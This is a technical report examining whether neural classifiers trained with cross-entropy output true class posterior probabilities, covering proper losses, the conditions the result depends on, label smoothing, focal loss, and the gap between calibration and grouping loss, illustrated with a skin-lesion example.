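# Do networks trained with cross-entropy output the true class probabilities?

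## The claim and the terms it uses

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. Developers usually train one by minimising cross-entropy loss on labelled examples. Many machine-learning papers assume that a large network, trained until this loss stops falling, returns something close to the true probability of each class for every input. The assumption has a sound mathematical basis, but it depends on conditions that real training may not meet.

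### One ambiguous image

Suppose a clinic photographs skin lesions and later biopsies each one to determine whether it is a mole, a melanoma or a keratosis (a harmless thickening of the skin). Of all the lesions that look exactly like the one in a particular photograph, 70% turn out to be moles, 20% melanomas and 10% keratoses. These percentages are the photograph's class posterior, which is the probability of each class given the input, under the distribution the data come from. They depend on the clinic's patients and camera, not on any trained network.

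The name comes from Bayes' rule, which builds the posterior out of more basic quantities:

$$P(\text{class} \mid \text{image}) = \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{class}) \, P(\text{class})}{P(\text{image})}$$

The posterior therefore depends directly on how common each class is. If the clinic began to see more melanoma patients, the posterior for melanoma given the same photograph would rise.

The Bayes classifier picks the most probable class under the true posterior. Here it picks "mole" and is wrong on 30% of such photographs, and no rule that uses only the photograph can do better. Picking the most probable class is a much weaker requirement than giving the right probabilities. A network that returned 98% mole, 1% melanoma and 1% keratosis would agree with the Bayes classifier but understate the chance of melanoma by a factor of 20.

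A network arrives at its probabilities in two steps. Its last layer computes one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax exponentiates logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 to get roughly 7, 2 and 1, then divides each by their sum to get 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Adding the same constant to all three logits leaves the result unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Because the outputs are positive and sum to one, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) interprets them as a probability distribution over classes given the input. But softmax outputs are positive and sum to one for any logits, even those of an untrained network.

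Each training photograph is labelled only with the class that the biopsy found, not with the probabilities 70%, 20% and 10%. The label is a one-hot list $y$, with 1 for that class and 0 for the others. Cross-entropy compares $y$ with the output $p$ by computing $-\sum_i y_i \log p_i$. Since every other term is zero, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. With an output of 70/20/10, the loss is 0.36 if the label is "mole", 1.61 if it is "melanoma" and 2.30 if it is "keratosis". Over many photographs of this kind, the labels occur in the true proportions, and the average loss is lowest when the output matches those proportions.

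### How papers state the claim

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, drew together proofs that for two classes went back to 1973. They showed that with one-hot labels, both squared error and cross-entropy have their lowest expected value when the outputs equal the posterior class probabilities. An output of 0.7 may therefore simply mean that the classes overlap. Around 1990 engineers often took any output that wasn't near 0 or 1 as a sign that the network needed more training, and Richard and Lippmann argued against this. They said the estimates would be good with sufficient training data, a complex enough network, and classes sampled in their correct proportions.

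Recent papers often state the conclusion with fewer conditions. A proof in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) begins by stating, without conditions, that a classifier trained to minimise cross-entropy "learns to approximate the posterior probability". *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) uses the notation of a conditional probability for the output because it is "intended to approximate the true posterior". *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) describes the posterior as what "a model trained on unlimited data converges to", which includes a condition on the amount of data but not on whether the network can represent the posterior or whether training finds it.

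Other papers use the claim to prove a theorem. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) propose a defence against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. One branch of their system trains on clean images only, and another on a mixture of clean and altered ones. They state in an appendix that "under sufficient model capacity and training convergence" a classifier approximates the true posterior. They then replace each branch's actual output with the posterior of its training data, and conclude that the clean branch will be the more confident of the two on clean images and the less confident on altered ones.

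The proof depends entirely on treating each branch's output as the posterior. If both branches return nearly 100% for most images regardless of the posterior, an inequality between posteriors need not hold between outputs. The conclusion about altered images is weaker still, because the clean branch never trained on them and its training loss does not directly constrain its outputs for them. Lei and colleagues also measured confidence directly and found the clean branch more confident on clean images, so that part of their result does not depend on the proof.

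A different use appears in *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026), by Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues, who adapt a network as its data change over time. They use a Kalman filter, a method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements, and treat each one-hot label as the network's output plus noise. They want that noise to average zero, and they prove that it does if the network is "sufficiently expressive" to equal the posterior at every input. For the skin photograph, an output of 0.7 for "mole" gives an error of +0.3 in 70% of cases and −0.7 in the other 30%, which averages to zero. An output of 0.9 would give an average error of −0.2. This lemma covers the best weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts) the network could have, but not the weights that training finds. Gerson and colleagues offer it as motivation for a modelling choice.

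### Why people want the posterior

The most direct use is in decisions where one kind of mistake costs more than another. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give the example of a biopsy, where a doctor weighs an invasive procedure on a healthy patient against a late cancer diagnosis. If a correct decision costs nothing, the best rule is to act whenever the posterior exceeds a threshold, for which *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the formula:

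$$\tau^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN} + C_{FP}}$$

Here $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative. If missing a melanoma is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold is 0.1. The ambiguous lesion has a melanoma probability of 0.2, so it should be biopsied even though it is probably a mole. If the network output 98/1/1 instead, the melanoma probability would be 0.01, which is below the threshold, and the patient would go home without a biopsy.

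Similarly, a selective classifier abstains when a confidence score, often the largest softmax output, falls below a threshold. Richard and Lippmann had in mind the reading of dollar amounts on cheques, where passing a doubtful cheque to a person may cost less than misreading it. If the aim is only to hand over the most doubtful fraction of cases, the classifier doesn't need the full posterior. It needs a score that ranks inputs by their chance of being classified correctly, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They found that rescaling confidence after training does little for abstention, since it rarely changes the ranking. The numerical values matter when the rule is absolute, such as "refer every case with more than a 20% chance of error".

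Posteriors can also be used to combine networks. By Bayes' rule, dividing each output by that class's frequency in the training data gives a number proportional to the likelihood, the probability of the input given the class. A clinic could multiply these numbers from a network for the photograph and another for a blood test, if the two inputs are independent within each class. Richard and Lippmann used this method in speech recognition to score whole words using networks that recognised parts of words, and reported far fewer word errors than with the raw outputs.

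Distillation depends more than any other use on the full set of probabilities. It trains a small "student" network on the outputs of a larger "teacher", usually alongside the original labels. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) treats the teacher's outputs as possibly noisy estimates of the class posterior. A perfect teacher would output 70/20/10 for the ambiguous photograph every time, whereas a one-hot label is a single draw, which might well be "melanoma". The paper shows that exact posteriors reduce the noise in the student's training, and that the benefit shrinks as the teacher's estimates get worse.

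### Two things the claim does not mean

The word "posterior" has another common use in machine learning. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its own weights, and the posterior over weights is that distribution after the training data have updated it. More data can remove doubt about which network is the right one, but the lesion in the photograph would still be a mole with probability 70%. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) compare small networks with posteriors they can compute exactly, and they say they are not claiming a posterior over weights. Morad and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks as teachers because such networks typically give better estimates of the class posterior.

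Calibration is also different from outputting the true class probabilities. A network is calibrated if, among the inputs given the same predicted probability for a class, the fraction that belong to that class equals that probability. For example, if a network gives 100 photographs a 70% probability of "mole" and 70 of them show moles, it is calibrated at that value. This holds even if the true probability was 90% for half of the photographs and 50% for the other half.

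A network that outputs the true posterior is therefore calibrated, but a calibrated network can still be wrong about individual probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues explain that calibration controls only averages, and they measure the remaining error as grouping loss. Calibration is enough for some purposes. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) requires only good calibration for a rule of the form "refer if risk is greater than p". Many authors nevertheless treat calibration and equality with the posterior as the same property. Morad and colleagues, for instance, equate how closely a teacher approximates the true class probabilities with how well calibrated it is. In this report, "posterior error" means the distance between the output and the true posterior.

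### The conditions

The argument from cross-entropy to the posterior needs five things:

1. The loss must be proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Cross-entropy is strictly proper: no other prediction does as well.
2. The network must be able to represent the posterior, so that some setting of its weights returns the right probabilities for every input.
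3. The training set must be large enough to stand in for the distribution it came from.
4. Training must end near the minimum of the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole distribution.
5. Users must apply the network to data from the same distribution, with the same class frequencies.

Theorists usually prove that the loss is proper and either assume the rest or set it aside. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, state their assumptions more explicitly than most. They assume that the network can compute the function with the lowest population loss, and their lemma concerns that function, whether or not training would find it. To conclude that output and posterior agree at every point, they also assume that both are continuous and that every input in the domain has positive probability density. Without some such requirement, the loss does not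 constrain the output for inputs that never occur.

*Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) likewise assumes that the available predictors include the true conditional distribution, and Morad and colleagues make the same assumption about their student network. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) calls infinite capacity a "standard assumption" and acknowledges that gradient descent, the usual training method, is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum. Agarwal and colleagues note that their version of the theorem identifies the best possible function but does not show that any particular architecture can represent or learn it.

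These theorems seldom mention the size of the training set because they concern the population loss. Nobody can compute that loss, so developers minimise the training loss, which is the average loss over the examples they have. According to *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), neural networks can often approximate any function in the limit of infinitely many parameters, but a finite network may fall short, which is a reason to build a larger one. The review adds that a network that is very flexible or trained for too long may overfit, fitting its training examples at the expense of new data.

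Large modern networks are often overparametrised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training label, including wrong ones. If the ambiguous photograph appears once in the training set with the label "melanoma", an output of 100% melanoma minimises its training loss, while an output of 20% minimises the population loss. "Trained to convergence" normally refers to the training loss, but the theorem requires the minimum of the population loss, and for these networks the two minima can be far apart.

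The claim requires the data to have the same distribution in training and in use, and this can fail even when training has gone perfectly. Duarte and colleagues note that physicists commonly train on equal numbers of signal and background events, although real signals may be very rare or may not exist. The output is then a posterior for the balanced training set, and it overstates the probability of a signal in the experiment's data.

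## Why the lowest expected cross-entropy is reached at the true posterior

The first of the five conditions is that the loss is proper. A short calculation shows that cross-entropy is proper, whatever the network or training set.

### One input

Take the ambiguous lesion again, and write $\eta$ for its true posterior (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and $p$ for a network's output. Class $i$ turns out to be correct a fraction $\eta_i$ of the time, and the loss is then $-\log p_i$. The expected loss is therefore

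$$L(p) = -\sum_i \eta_i \log p_i$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_i \eta_i \log \eta_i$ splits it into two parts:

$$L(p) = \underbrace{-\sum_i \eta_i \log \eta_i}_{\text{entropy of } \eta} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_i \eta_i \log \frac{\eta_i}{p_i}}_{\mathrm{KL}(\eta \,\|\, p)}$$

The entropy measures how uncertain the class is. It does not contain $p$, so nothing about the network can change it. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior to the output, which is never negative. To see why, use the fact that $\log x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Setting $x = p_i/\eta_i$ gives

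$$-\mathrm{KL}(\eta \,\|\, p) = \sum_i \eta_i \log \frac{p_i}{\eta_i} \;\le\; \sum_i \eta_i \left(\frac{p_i}{\eta_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i p_i - \sum_i \eta_i = 0$$

The two sums cancel because both lists of probabilities add up to one. Equality holds only when $p_i = \eta_i$ for every class, so any output other than the true posterior has a higher expected loss.

For the lesion the entropy is 0.802, and no network can have a lower expected loss on such photographs. Other outputs do worse:

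| Output (mole, melanoma, keratosis) | Expected loss | Excess over the entropy | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.802 | 0 | mole |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.972 | 0.171 | mole |
| one third each | 1.099 | 0.297 | tie |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.396 | 0.594 | mole |

The 90/5/5 output predicts "mole", as the Bayes classifier does, so its error rate is no higher than the true posterior's. Its extra loss comes entirely from assigning the wrong probabilities. The 98/1/1 output also predicts the right class, but its expected loss is higher than that of an output that gives each class a probability of one third, because the loss is 4.61 whenever the lesion is not a mole, which happens 30% of the time.

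### Why one-hot labels are enough

The expected loss contains the true probabilities, which nobody observes because a biopsy returns a single class. Cross-entropy works with single-class labels because it is linear in the label. In $-\sum_i y_i \log p_i$, each $y_i$ multiplies a number that does not depend on the label, so averaging the loss over many lesions of the same kind has the same effect as replacing $y_i$ with its average. Since $y_i$ is always 0 or 1, its average is the frequency of class $i$, which is 0.7 for "mole".

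Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993) illustrate this in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities* with 100 patients who share a symptom, 90 of whom have a disease. A model trained only on the labels, ninety ones and ten zeros, minimises cross-entropy by outputting 0.9 for each patient. An output of 1 would give an infinite loss on the ten healthy patients.

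The same balance appears in the steps of training. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logit $z_i$ is $p_i - y_i$, and gradient descent moves the logit in the opposite direction. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for "mole". Each mole then pushes the mole logit up with strength 0.1, and each other lesion pushes it down with strength 0.9. Since 70% of the lesions are moles, the average upward push is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the average downward push is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the output falls. At an output of 0.7, both pushes average 0.21 and cancel.

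Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so we can't count how often each class occurs for a single photograph. Hampshire and Pearlmutter (1990), in *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function*, dealt with this by grouping inputs into regions where the density of each class is roughly constant. They assumed that a finite number of regions is enough. One exception they described is a fractal coastline, where no scale of observation is fine enough to separate land from sea near the shore.

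The population loss needs no grouping, because it averages over the whole distribution. Writing $\eta(x)$ and $p(x)$ for the posterior and the output at input $x$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{entropy of } \eta(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\eta(x) \,\|\, p(x))\big]$$

If nothing restricts the function $p$, setting $p(x) = \eta(x)$ separately at each input gives the lowest expected cross-entropy. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives a general theorem that a loss is strictly proper if and only if its expected value is lowest only at the true conditional distributions, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero.

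The first term is the irreducible loss, which remains even when the output equals the posterior everywhere. Its value is usually unknown on real data, so a measured loss alone usually can't show how close the outputs are to the posterior. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.85 on new photographs. If the lesions are so ambiguous that the irreducible loss is 0.80, the network's outputs are close to the posterior on average. If almost every lesion has an obvious class, the same loss means that the outputs are, on average, far from the posterior.

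The irreducible loss is the same for every network, so among the functions that a given network can compute, the one with the lowest population loss also has the lowest average KL divergence from the posterior. Miller and colleagues proved the corresponding result for every loss that has its minimum at the posterior. If a model cannot reach the posterior, minimizing the loss brings it as close as it can get, with closeness measured by the loss itself.

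### Proper losses

Cross-entropy is one of many losses with this property, and the general idea comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel trace it to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a scoring method that dishonest forecasters could not exploit. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% should expect the best score from reporting 70%. John McCarthy stated the general concept of a proper loss in 1956.

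Unlike expected cross-entropy, expected absolute error is not always lowest at the true probability. If rain has a 70% chance and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected absolute error is $0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$. This is lowest at $p = 1$, so the forecaster does best by claiming that rain is certain.

Expected squared error, the loss Brier proposed, is also lowest at the true posterior. Shoemaker, Carlin and colleagues (1991) write it as a constant plus the squared distance between the outputs and the posterior in *Least-Squares Learning and Approximation of Posterior Probabilities on Classification Problems*. For the lesion, the constant is 0.46, and an output of 90/5/5 adds $0.2^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.065$. The constant corresponds to the entropy in expected cross-entropy, and the squared distance corresponds to the KL divergence. Waghmare and Ziegel define such a pair for every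 proper loss.

Strictly proper losses all have their lowest expected value at the true posterior, but they can rank other outputs differently, so the choice between them matters when a network falls short of the posterior. For example, an output of 70% mole, 29.9% melanoma and 0.1% keratosis is better than 90/5/5 by squared error, with an excess of 0.020 against 0.065. It is worse by cross-entropy, with an excess of 0.380 against 0.171, because cross-entropy rises steeply when a class that does occur gets a probability near zero.

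### The proofs of 1990 to 1993

Neural-network researchers first proved the result for squared error. Hampshire and Pearlmutter credit Richard Duda and Peter Hart's 1973 textbook with the proof for a simple perceptron (a network with one layer of weights), and several authors adapted it to multi-layer networks in the late 1980s. Hampshire and Pearlmutter then asked which other losses give the same result. They considered networks with a separate output between 0 and 1 for each class, and losses that depend only on the gap between the output and its target of 0 or 1.

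If $f$ is the loss as a function of that gap, the expected loss for one output is $\eta f(1-p) + (1-\eta) f(p)$. Its derivative is zero at $p = \eta$ for every possible $\eta$ only if

$$(1-p)\, f'(p) = p\, f'(1-p)$$

Squared error satisfies this condition, since both sides equal $2p(1-p)$. Cross-entropy also satisfies it, since $f(u) = -\log(1-u)$ makes both sides equal 1. A fourth-power loss does not, and its minimum for Miller and colleagues' 90-in-100 patients is at about 0.68, which is enough to identify the more probable outcome but well below its true probability of 0.9.

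Miller and colleagues dropped the requirement that the loss depend only on the gap, and found necessary and sufficient conditions for the expected loss to be lowest at the conditional probability. Squared error and cross-entropy are two of the simplest losses that meet these conditions and treat the two classes symmetrically. A 1966 theorem by Emir Shuford and co-authors, restated in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024), had already characterised all differentiable strictly proper losses for two classes. Neither of the neural-network papers cites the 1966 work.

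Matching the Bayes classifier requires only identifying the class with the largest posterior, so Hampshire and Pearlmutter also studied a second family of training objectives, which reward a network for making the correct class's output larger than every other output. With unlimited data, a network trained on these objectives identifies the most probable class if that class's probability exceeds one half, but its outputs do not estimate the posterior.

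### From excess loss to classification error

For two classes, a chain of inequalities connects the loss to the quality of decisions. Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, include it in their main theorem:

$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(p(x) - \eta(x))^2\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{excess error})^2$$

Here $p$ and $\eta$ are the output and the true probability for one of the two classes. The excess loss is the population loss minus the irreducible loss, and the excess error is the network's error rate minus the Bayes error. The middle quantity is a posterior error because it compares the output with the true posterior at each input, though Ji and colleagues call it "calibration error".

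The first inequality holds because the excess loss is the average KL divergence, as derived above. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence between two lists of probabilities is at least half the square of their total absolute difference. With two classes that total is $2|p - \eta|$, so the divergence is at least $2(p-\eta)^2$.

For the second inequality, a network makes an avoidable mistake only when $p$ and $\eta$ lie on opposite sides of one half. If $\eta = 0.6$, predicting the less probable class is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%. In general, the extra error is $|2\eta - 1|$. When $p$ is on the wrong side of one half, it differs from $\eta$ by at least $|\eta - \tfrac12|$, so the extra error is at most $2|p - \eta|$. An average absolute difference never exceeds the root-mean-square difference, so the extra error averaged over inputs is at most twice the root-mean-square posterior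 error. Squaring gives the inequality.

A low excess loss thus guarantees a low posterior error, which in turn guarantees a low excess error. The converses don't hold. As with the lesion, the predicted class can be right, and the excess error zero, while the probabilities are badly wrong. If a class has a true probability of 1% and the output for it shrinks towards zero, the squared posterior error never exceeds 0.0001, but the expected loss grows without limit.

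The guarantees are also loose. An excess loss of 0.02 guarantees a root-mean-square posterior error of at most 0.1, but the excess error could still be as high as 20 percentage points under the bound. To guarantee an excess error of at most one point, the excess loss would have to be no more than 0.00005. The bounds also concern averages, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 is possible when the output is exact for 96% of inputs and wrong by 0.5 for the other 4%, which could all be one rare kind of patient.

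Ji and colleagues describe this part of their theorem as a restatement of older results. In *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, Zhang (2004) studied classifiers trained on a convex loss that is always at least as large as the classification error. He showed that such training can generally be understood as estimating the conditional probability of a class. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) related the excess loss to the excess classification error for general losses of this kind. Pinsker's inequality holds for any number of classes, and for cross-entropy the bound relating excess loss to excess error carries over to many classes unchanged.

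### Label smoothing

Developers often modify cross-entropy to improve accuracy, and several common modifications move its minimum away from the posterior. Giving some classes extra weight is one of them. Another is label smoothing, which replaces the one-hot label with a mixture. With $K$ classes and a strength $\varepsilon$, every class gets $\varepsilon/K$ and the labelled class gets a further $1 - \varepsilon$. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the expected loss is now lowest at the average of the smoothed labels:

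$$p_i = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\eta_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the value the 2026 benchmark *probly* uses, the best output for the lesion is about (0.663, 0.213, 0.123) instead of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Hampshire and Pearlmutter found in 1990 that targets other than 0 and 1 shift the minimum in this way.

*Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) points out that label smoothing gives the same expected labels as random label errors. In the clinic, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ corresponds to a laboratory that replaces one biopsy result in fifteen with one of the other two classes at random. A network at the minimum would output the correct posterior for that laboratory's labels, which can differ enough from the true posterior to change a decision. At the earlier biopsy threshold of 0.1, a patient with an 8% chance of melanoma should not have a biopsy, but the smoothed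 output of 10.5% leads to one.

If a network were at the smoothed minimum, anyone who knew $\varepsilon$ could recover the posterior by subtracting $\varepsilon/K$ and dividing by $1 - \varepsilon$. The formula also leaves the order of confidence across inputs unchanged, so smoothing should not affect a classifier that abstains on its least confident cases. But in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image networks from scratch, varying only the smoothing strength, and found that stronger smoothing made abstention worse. When they allowed an error rate of 1% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly every image.

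Their explanation is that smoothing holds down the largest logit more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. The formula for the minimum would preserve the ranking only if the network fitted the smoothed posterior equally well everywhere. Xia and colleagues add that smoothing is so common on ImageNet that some papers don't mention using it, and a reader may not know which target a published network was trained on.

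### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of the labelled class $y$ by $(1 - p_y)^\gamma$, which shrinks the loss on examples where the network gives that class a high probability. With $\gamma = 2$, an example whose labelled class gets a probability of 0.9 counts for a hundredth of its usual loss. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. Engineers introduced focal loss for object detection and use it where some classes are much rarer than others.

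In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved that the most probable class always gets the largest output at the minimum of expected focal loss, so the decision is right. They also proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any $\gamma > 0$. With $\gamma = 2$, the output that minimizes the expected loss for the lesion is about (0.54, 0.29, 0.17). If the largest output at the minimum is between 0.5 and 1, it always understates the true probability, but a lower one can overstate it when there are many classes.

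They also derived an exact correction. Compute the following for each class and rescale the results to sum to one:

$$h(p_i) = \frac{p_i}{(1-p_i)^\gamma - \gamma (1-p_i)^{\gamma-1} p_i \log p_i}$$

In a synthetic three-class problem with a known posterior, small networks trained with focal loss predicted the right classes but were underconfident. The correction made their outputs match the posterior almost exactly, while temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, left a large gap.

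The correction improved calibration on a dataset of house-number photographs but worsened it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that the larger networks never reached the minimum of the focal loss because they overfitted the one-hot labels and became overconfident. Focal loss lowers confidence, so the two errors can partly cancel. The CIFAR-10 results fit this account. The value of $\gamma$ with the best calibration was 0 for an 8-layer network, 2 for a 110-layer network, and 3 for the 110-layer network trained on a tenth of the data. Good calibration after training with focal loss therefore doesn't show that the loss has its minimum at the posterior.

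## What calibration measures and what it leaves out

A calibrated classifier can be wrong enough about individual inputs to reverse decisions. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that predicts a patient's risk of cancer. Of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.6, 60% have cancer. But every patient in one half of this group could have cancer and only 20% in the other half, even if the input data distinguish the two halves.

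The output is then wrong by 0.4 for every patient in the group. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk exceeds one half, they treat the whole group, including the half whose true risk is below one half. The classifier errs on 40% of these patients, while the Bayes classifier would err on 10%.

### The three parts of the expected loss

As before, $p$ is the network's output at an input and $\eta$ is the true posterior there. Let $c$ be the average of $\eta$ over all inputs that receive the same output $p$. In the cancer example, $c$ is 0.6, the frequency of cancer in the group. A network is calibrated if $p = c$ everywhere, and it outputs the posterior if $p = \eta$ everywhere.

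For cross-entropy, also called log-loss, the expected loss at one input is the entropy of $\eta$ plus the KL divergence from $\eta$ to $p$. Inserting $c$ splits the divergence in two:

$$\sum_i \eta_i \log \frac{\eta_i}{p_i} = \sum_i \eta_i \log \frac{\eta_i}{c_i} + \sum_i \eta_i \log \frac{c_i}{p_i}$$

Inputs that share an output have the same $p$ and the same $c$, and their average $\eta$ is $c$. Averaging over them turns the last sum into $\sum_i c_i \log (c_i/p_i)$, the divergence from $c$ to $p$, so the expected loss has three parts. Squared error splits the same way, because in $(p - \eta)^2 = \big((p - c) + (c - \eta)\big)^2$ the cross term averages to zero.

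| Part of the expected loss | Log-loss | Cancer group | Squared error, two classes | Cancer group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | average of $\mathrm{KL}(c \,\Vert\, p)$ | 0 | average of $(p - c)^2$ | 0 |
| Grouping loss | average of $\mathrm{KL}(\eta \,\Vert\, c)$ | 0.423 | average of $(c - \eta)^2$ | 0.16 |
| Irreducible loss | average entropy of $\eta$ | 0.250 | average of $\eta(1 - \eta)$ | 0.08 |
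| Total | | 0.673 | | 0.24 |

The grouping loss under squared error is $\tfrac12(0.6 - 1)^2 + \tfrac12(0.6 - 0.2)^2 = 0.16$ if we count only the error in the probability of cancer. Adding the squared error for "no cancer" doubles every figure in that column.

Posterior error is the sum of the calibration loss and the grouping loss. A calibrated network has a small calibration loss, but its grouping loss can be as large as the variation in the labels allows. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an extreme case. Half of all inputs have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and the classifier always outputs 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, but its output contains no information about the class. The paper also proves that under log-loss the grouping loss equals the information about the class that is in the input but not in the output.

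According to *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021), Murphy and Winkler noticed in 1977 that perfect calibration can leave such a remainder, which Kull and Flach later named grouping loss. Grouping loss is zero only if all inputs with the same output have the same posterior. A network can meet that condition and still be badly calibrated. For example, a two-class network that returned the square of the posterior would have zero grouping loss, and taking the square root of its output would recover the posterior.

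Which part of the loss is irreducible depends on the input. If the cancer classifier's data did not distinguish the two halves of the group, 0.6 would be the true posterior for every patient in it, and the 0.16 would be part of the irreducible loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore split the irreducible loss into a part that further measurements could remove and a part that they could not.

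### Recalibration and the grouping loss

Developers often correct a trained network by using held-out data to fit a function that maps each output to a new one. Two such methods are temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing function from score to observed frequency. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for any proper loss, the best possible function replaces $p$ with $c$ and lowers the expected loss by exactly the calibration loss. The grouping loss and the irreducible loss remain, and their sum is called the refinement error.

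No function of the output can separate the two halves of the cancer group, because the network outputs 0.6 for both. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that an invertible correction leaves the grouping loss unchanged. Temperature scaling is invertible on the full list of probabilities, so it doesn't change that list's grouping loss. A correction that maps different outputs to one value can increase the grouping loss if the inputs it merges have different true frequencies.

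### Calibrated, accurate and wrong for every input

It may seem that calibration and the best possible accuracy together would force the outputs close to the posterior. Perez-Lebel and colleagues refute this with a two-class classifier that outputs only 0.2 or 0.7. A version with round numbers works as follows:

| Output | True probability, first half of these inputs | True probability, second half | Average |
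|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.7 |

The averages match the outputs, so the classifier is calibrated. Every output is on the same side of one half as the true probability, so the predicted class agrees with the Bayes classifier. But every output differs from the true probability by 0.15, which is enough to change decisions at other thresholds, such as the biopsy threshold of 0.1.

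The same thing can happen with an ordinary last layer. A two-class network takes a fixed weighted sum of its final features, the numbers computed just before the logits, and converts it into a probability. Inputs with different features but the same weighted sum get the same output. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a posterior that lies above the output for some of these inputs and below it by the same amount for others. These deviations average out, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated, and they never move the posterior across one half, so its accuracy is optimal. Its outputs still differ from the posterior almost everywhere. These constructions prove only that calibration and accuracy cannot rule out such errors.

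Textbooks as well as research papers blur the distinction between calibrated probabilities and true class probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues quote a 2013 textbook in which Kuhn and Johnson require calibrated probabilities to "effectively reflect the true likelihood of the event of interest".

How much harm a grouping loss does depends on where the decision threshold lies. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive bounds that need only the grouping loss $g$ and the frequency $c$ of a group. When both kinds of mistake cost the same and $c$ is at least one half, the extra error rate of a calibrated classifier satisfies

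$$2\Big[g - (1 - c)\big(c - \tfrac12\big)\Big] \;\le\; \text{extra error} \;\le\; \sqrt{g + \big(c - \tfrac12\big)^2} - \big(c - \tfrac12\big)$$

If the left side is negative, the lower bound is zero. For the cancer group, the bounds are 24 and 31 percentage points, and the actual figure is 30. For the inputs with output 0.7 in the table above, $g$ is 0.0225 and the lower bound is zero, which is consistent with every decision there being right. A given grouping loss does the most harm when the calibrated probability is near the threshold, because small errors can then change the decision.

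### Calibration with more than two classes

With several classes, "the predicted probability" can mean different things, and *Beyond Calibration* distinguishes three versions of calibration:

- **Top-label calibration** concerns only the predicted class. Among inputs whose largest output is 0.7, the prediction is right 70% of the time.
- **Classwise calibration** applies to each class separately. Among photographs given a melanoma probability of 0.2, 20% show melanomas, and likewise for every other class and value.
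- **Joint calibration** applies to the whole list. Among photographs given 70/20/10, the classes occur in exactly those proportions.

Suppose a network outputs 70% mole, 10% melanoma and 20% keratosis for every photograph in a set, and the true frequencies are 70%, 20% and 10%. If it is evaluated only on these photographs, it has perfect top-label calibration, but the probability it outputs for melanoma is half the true frequency.

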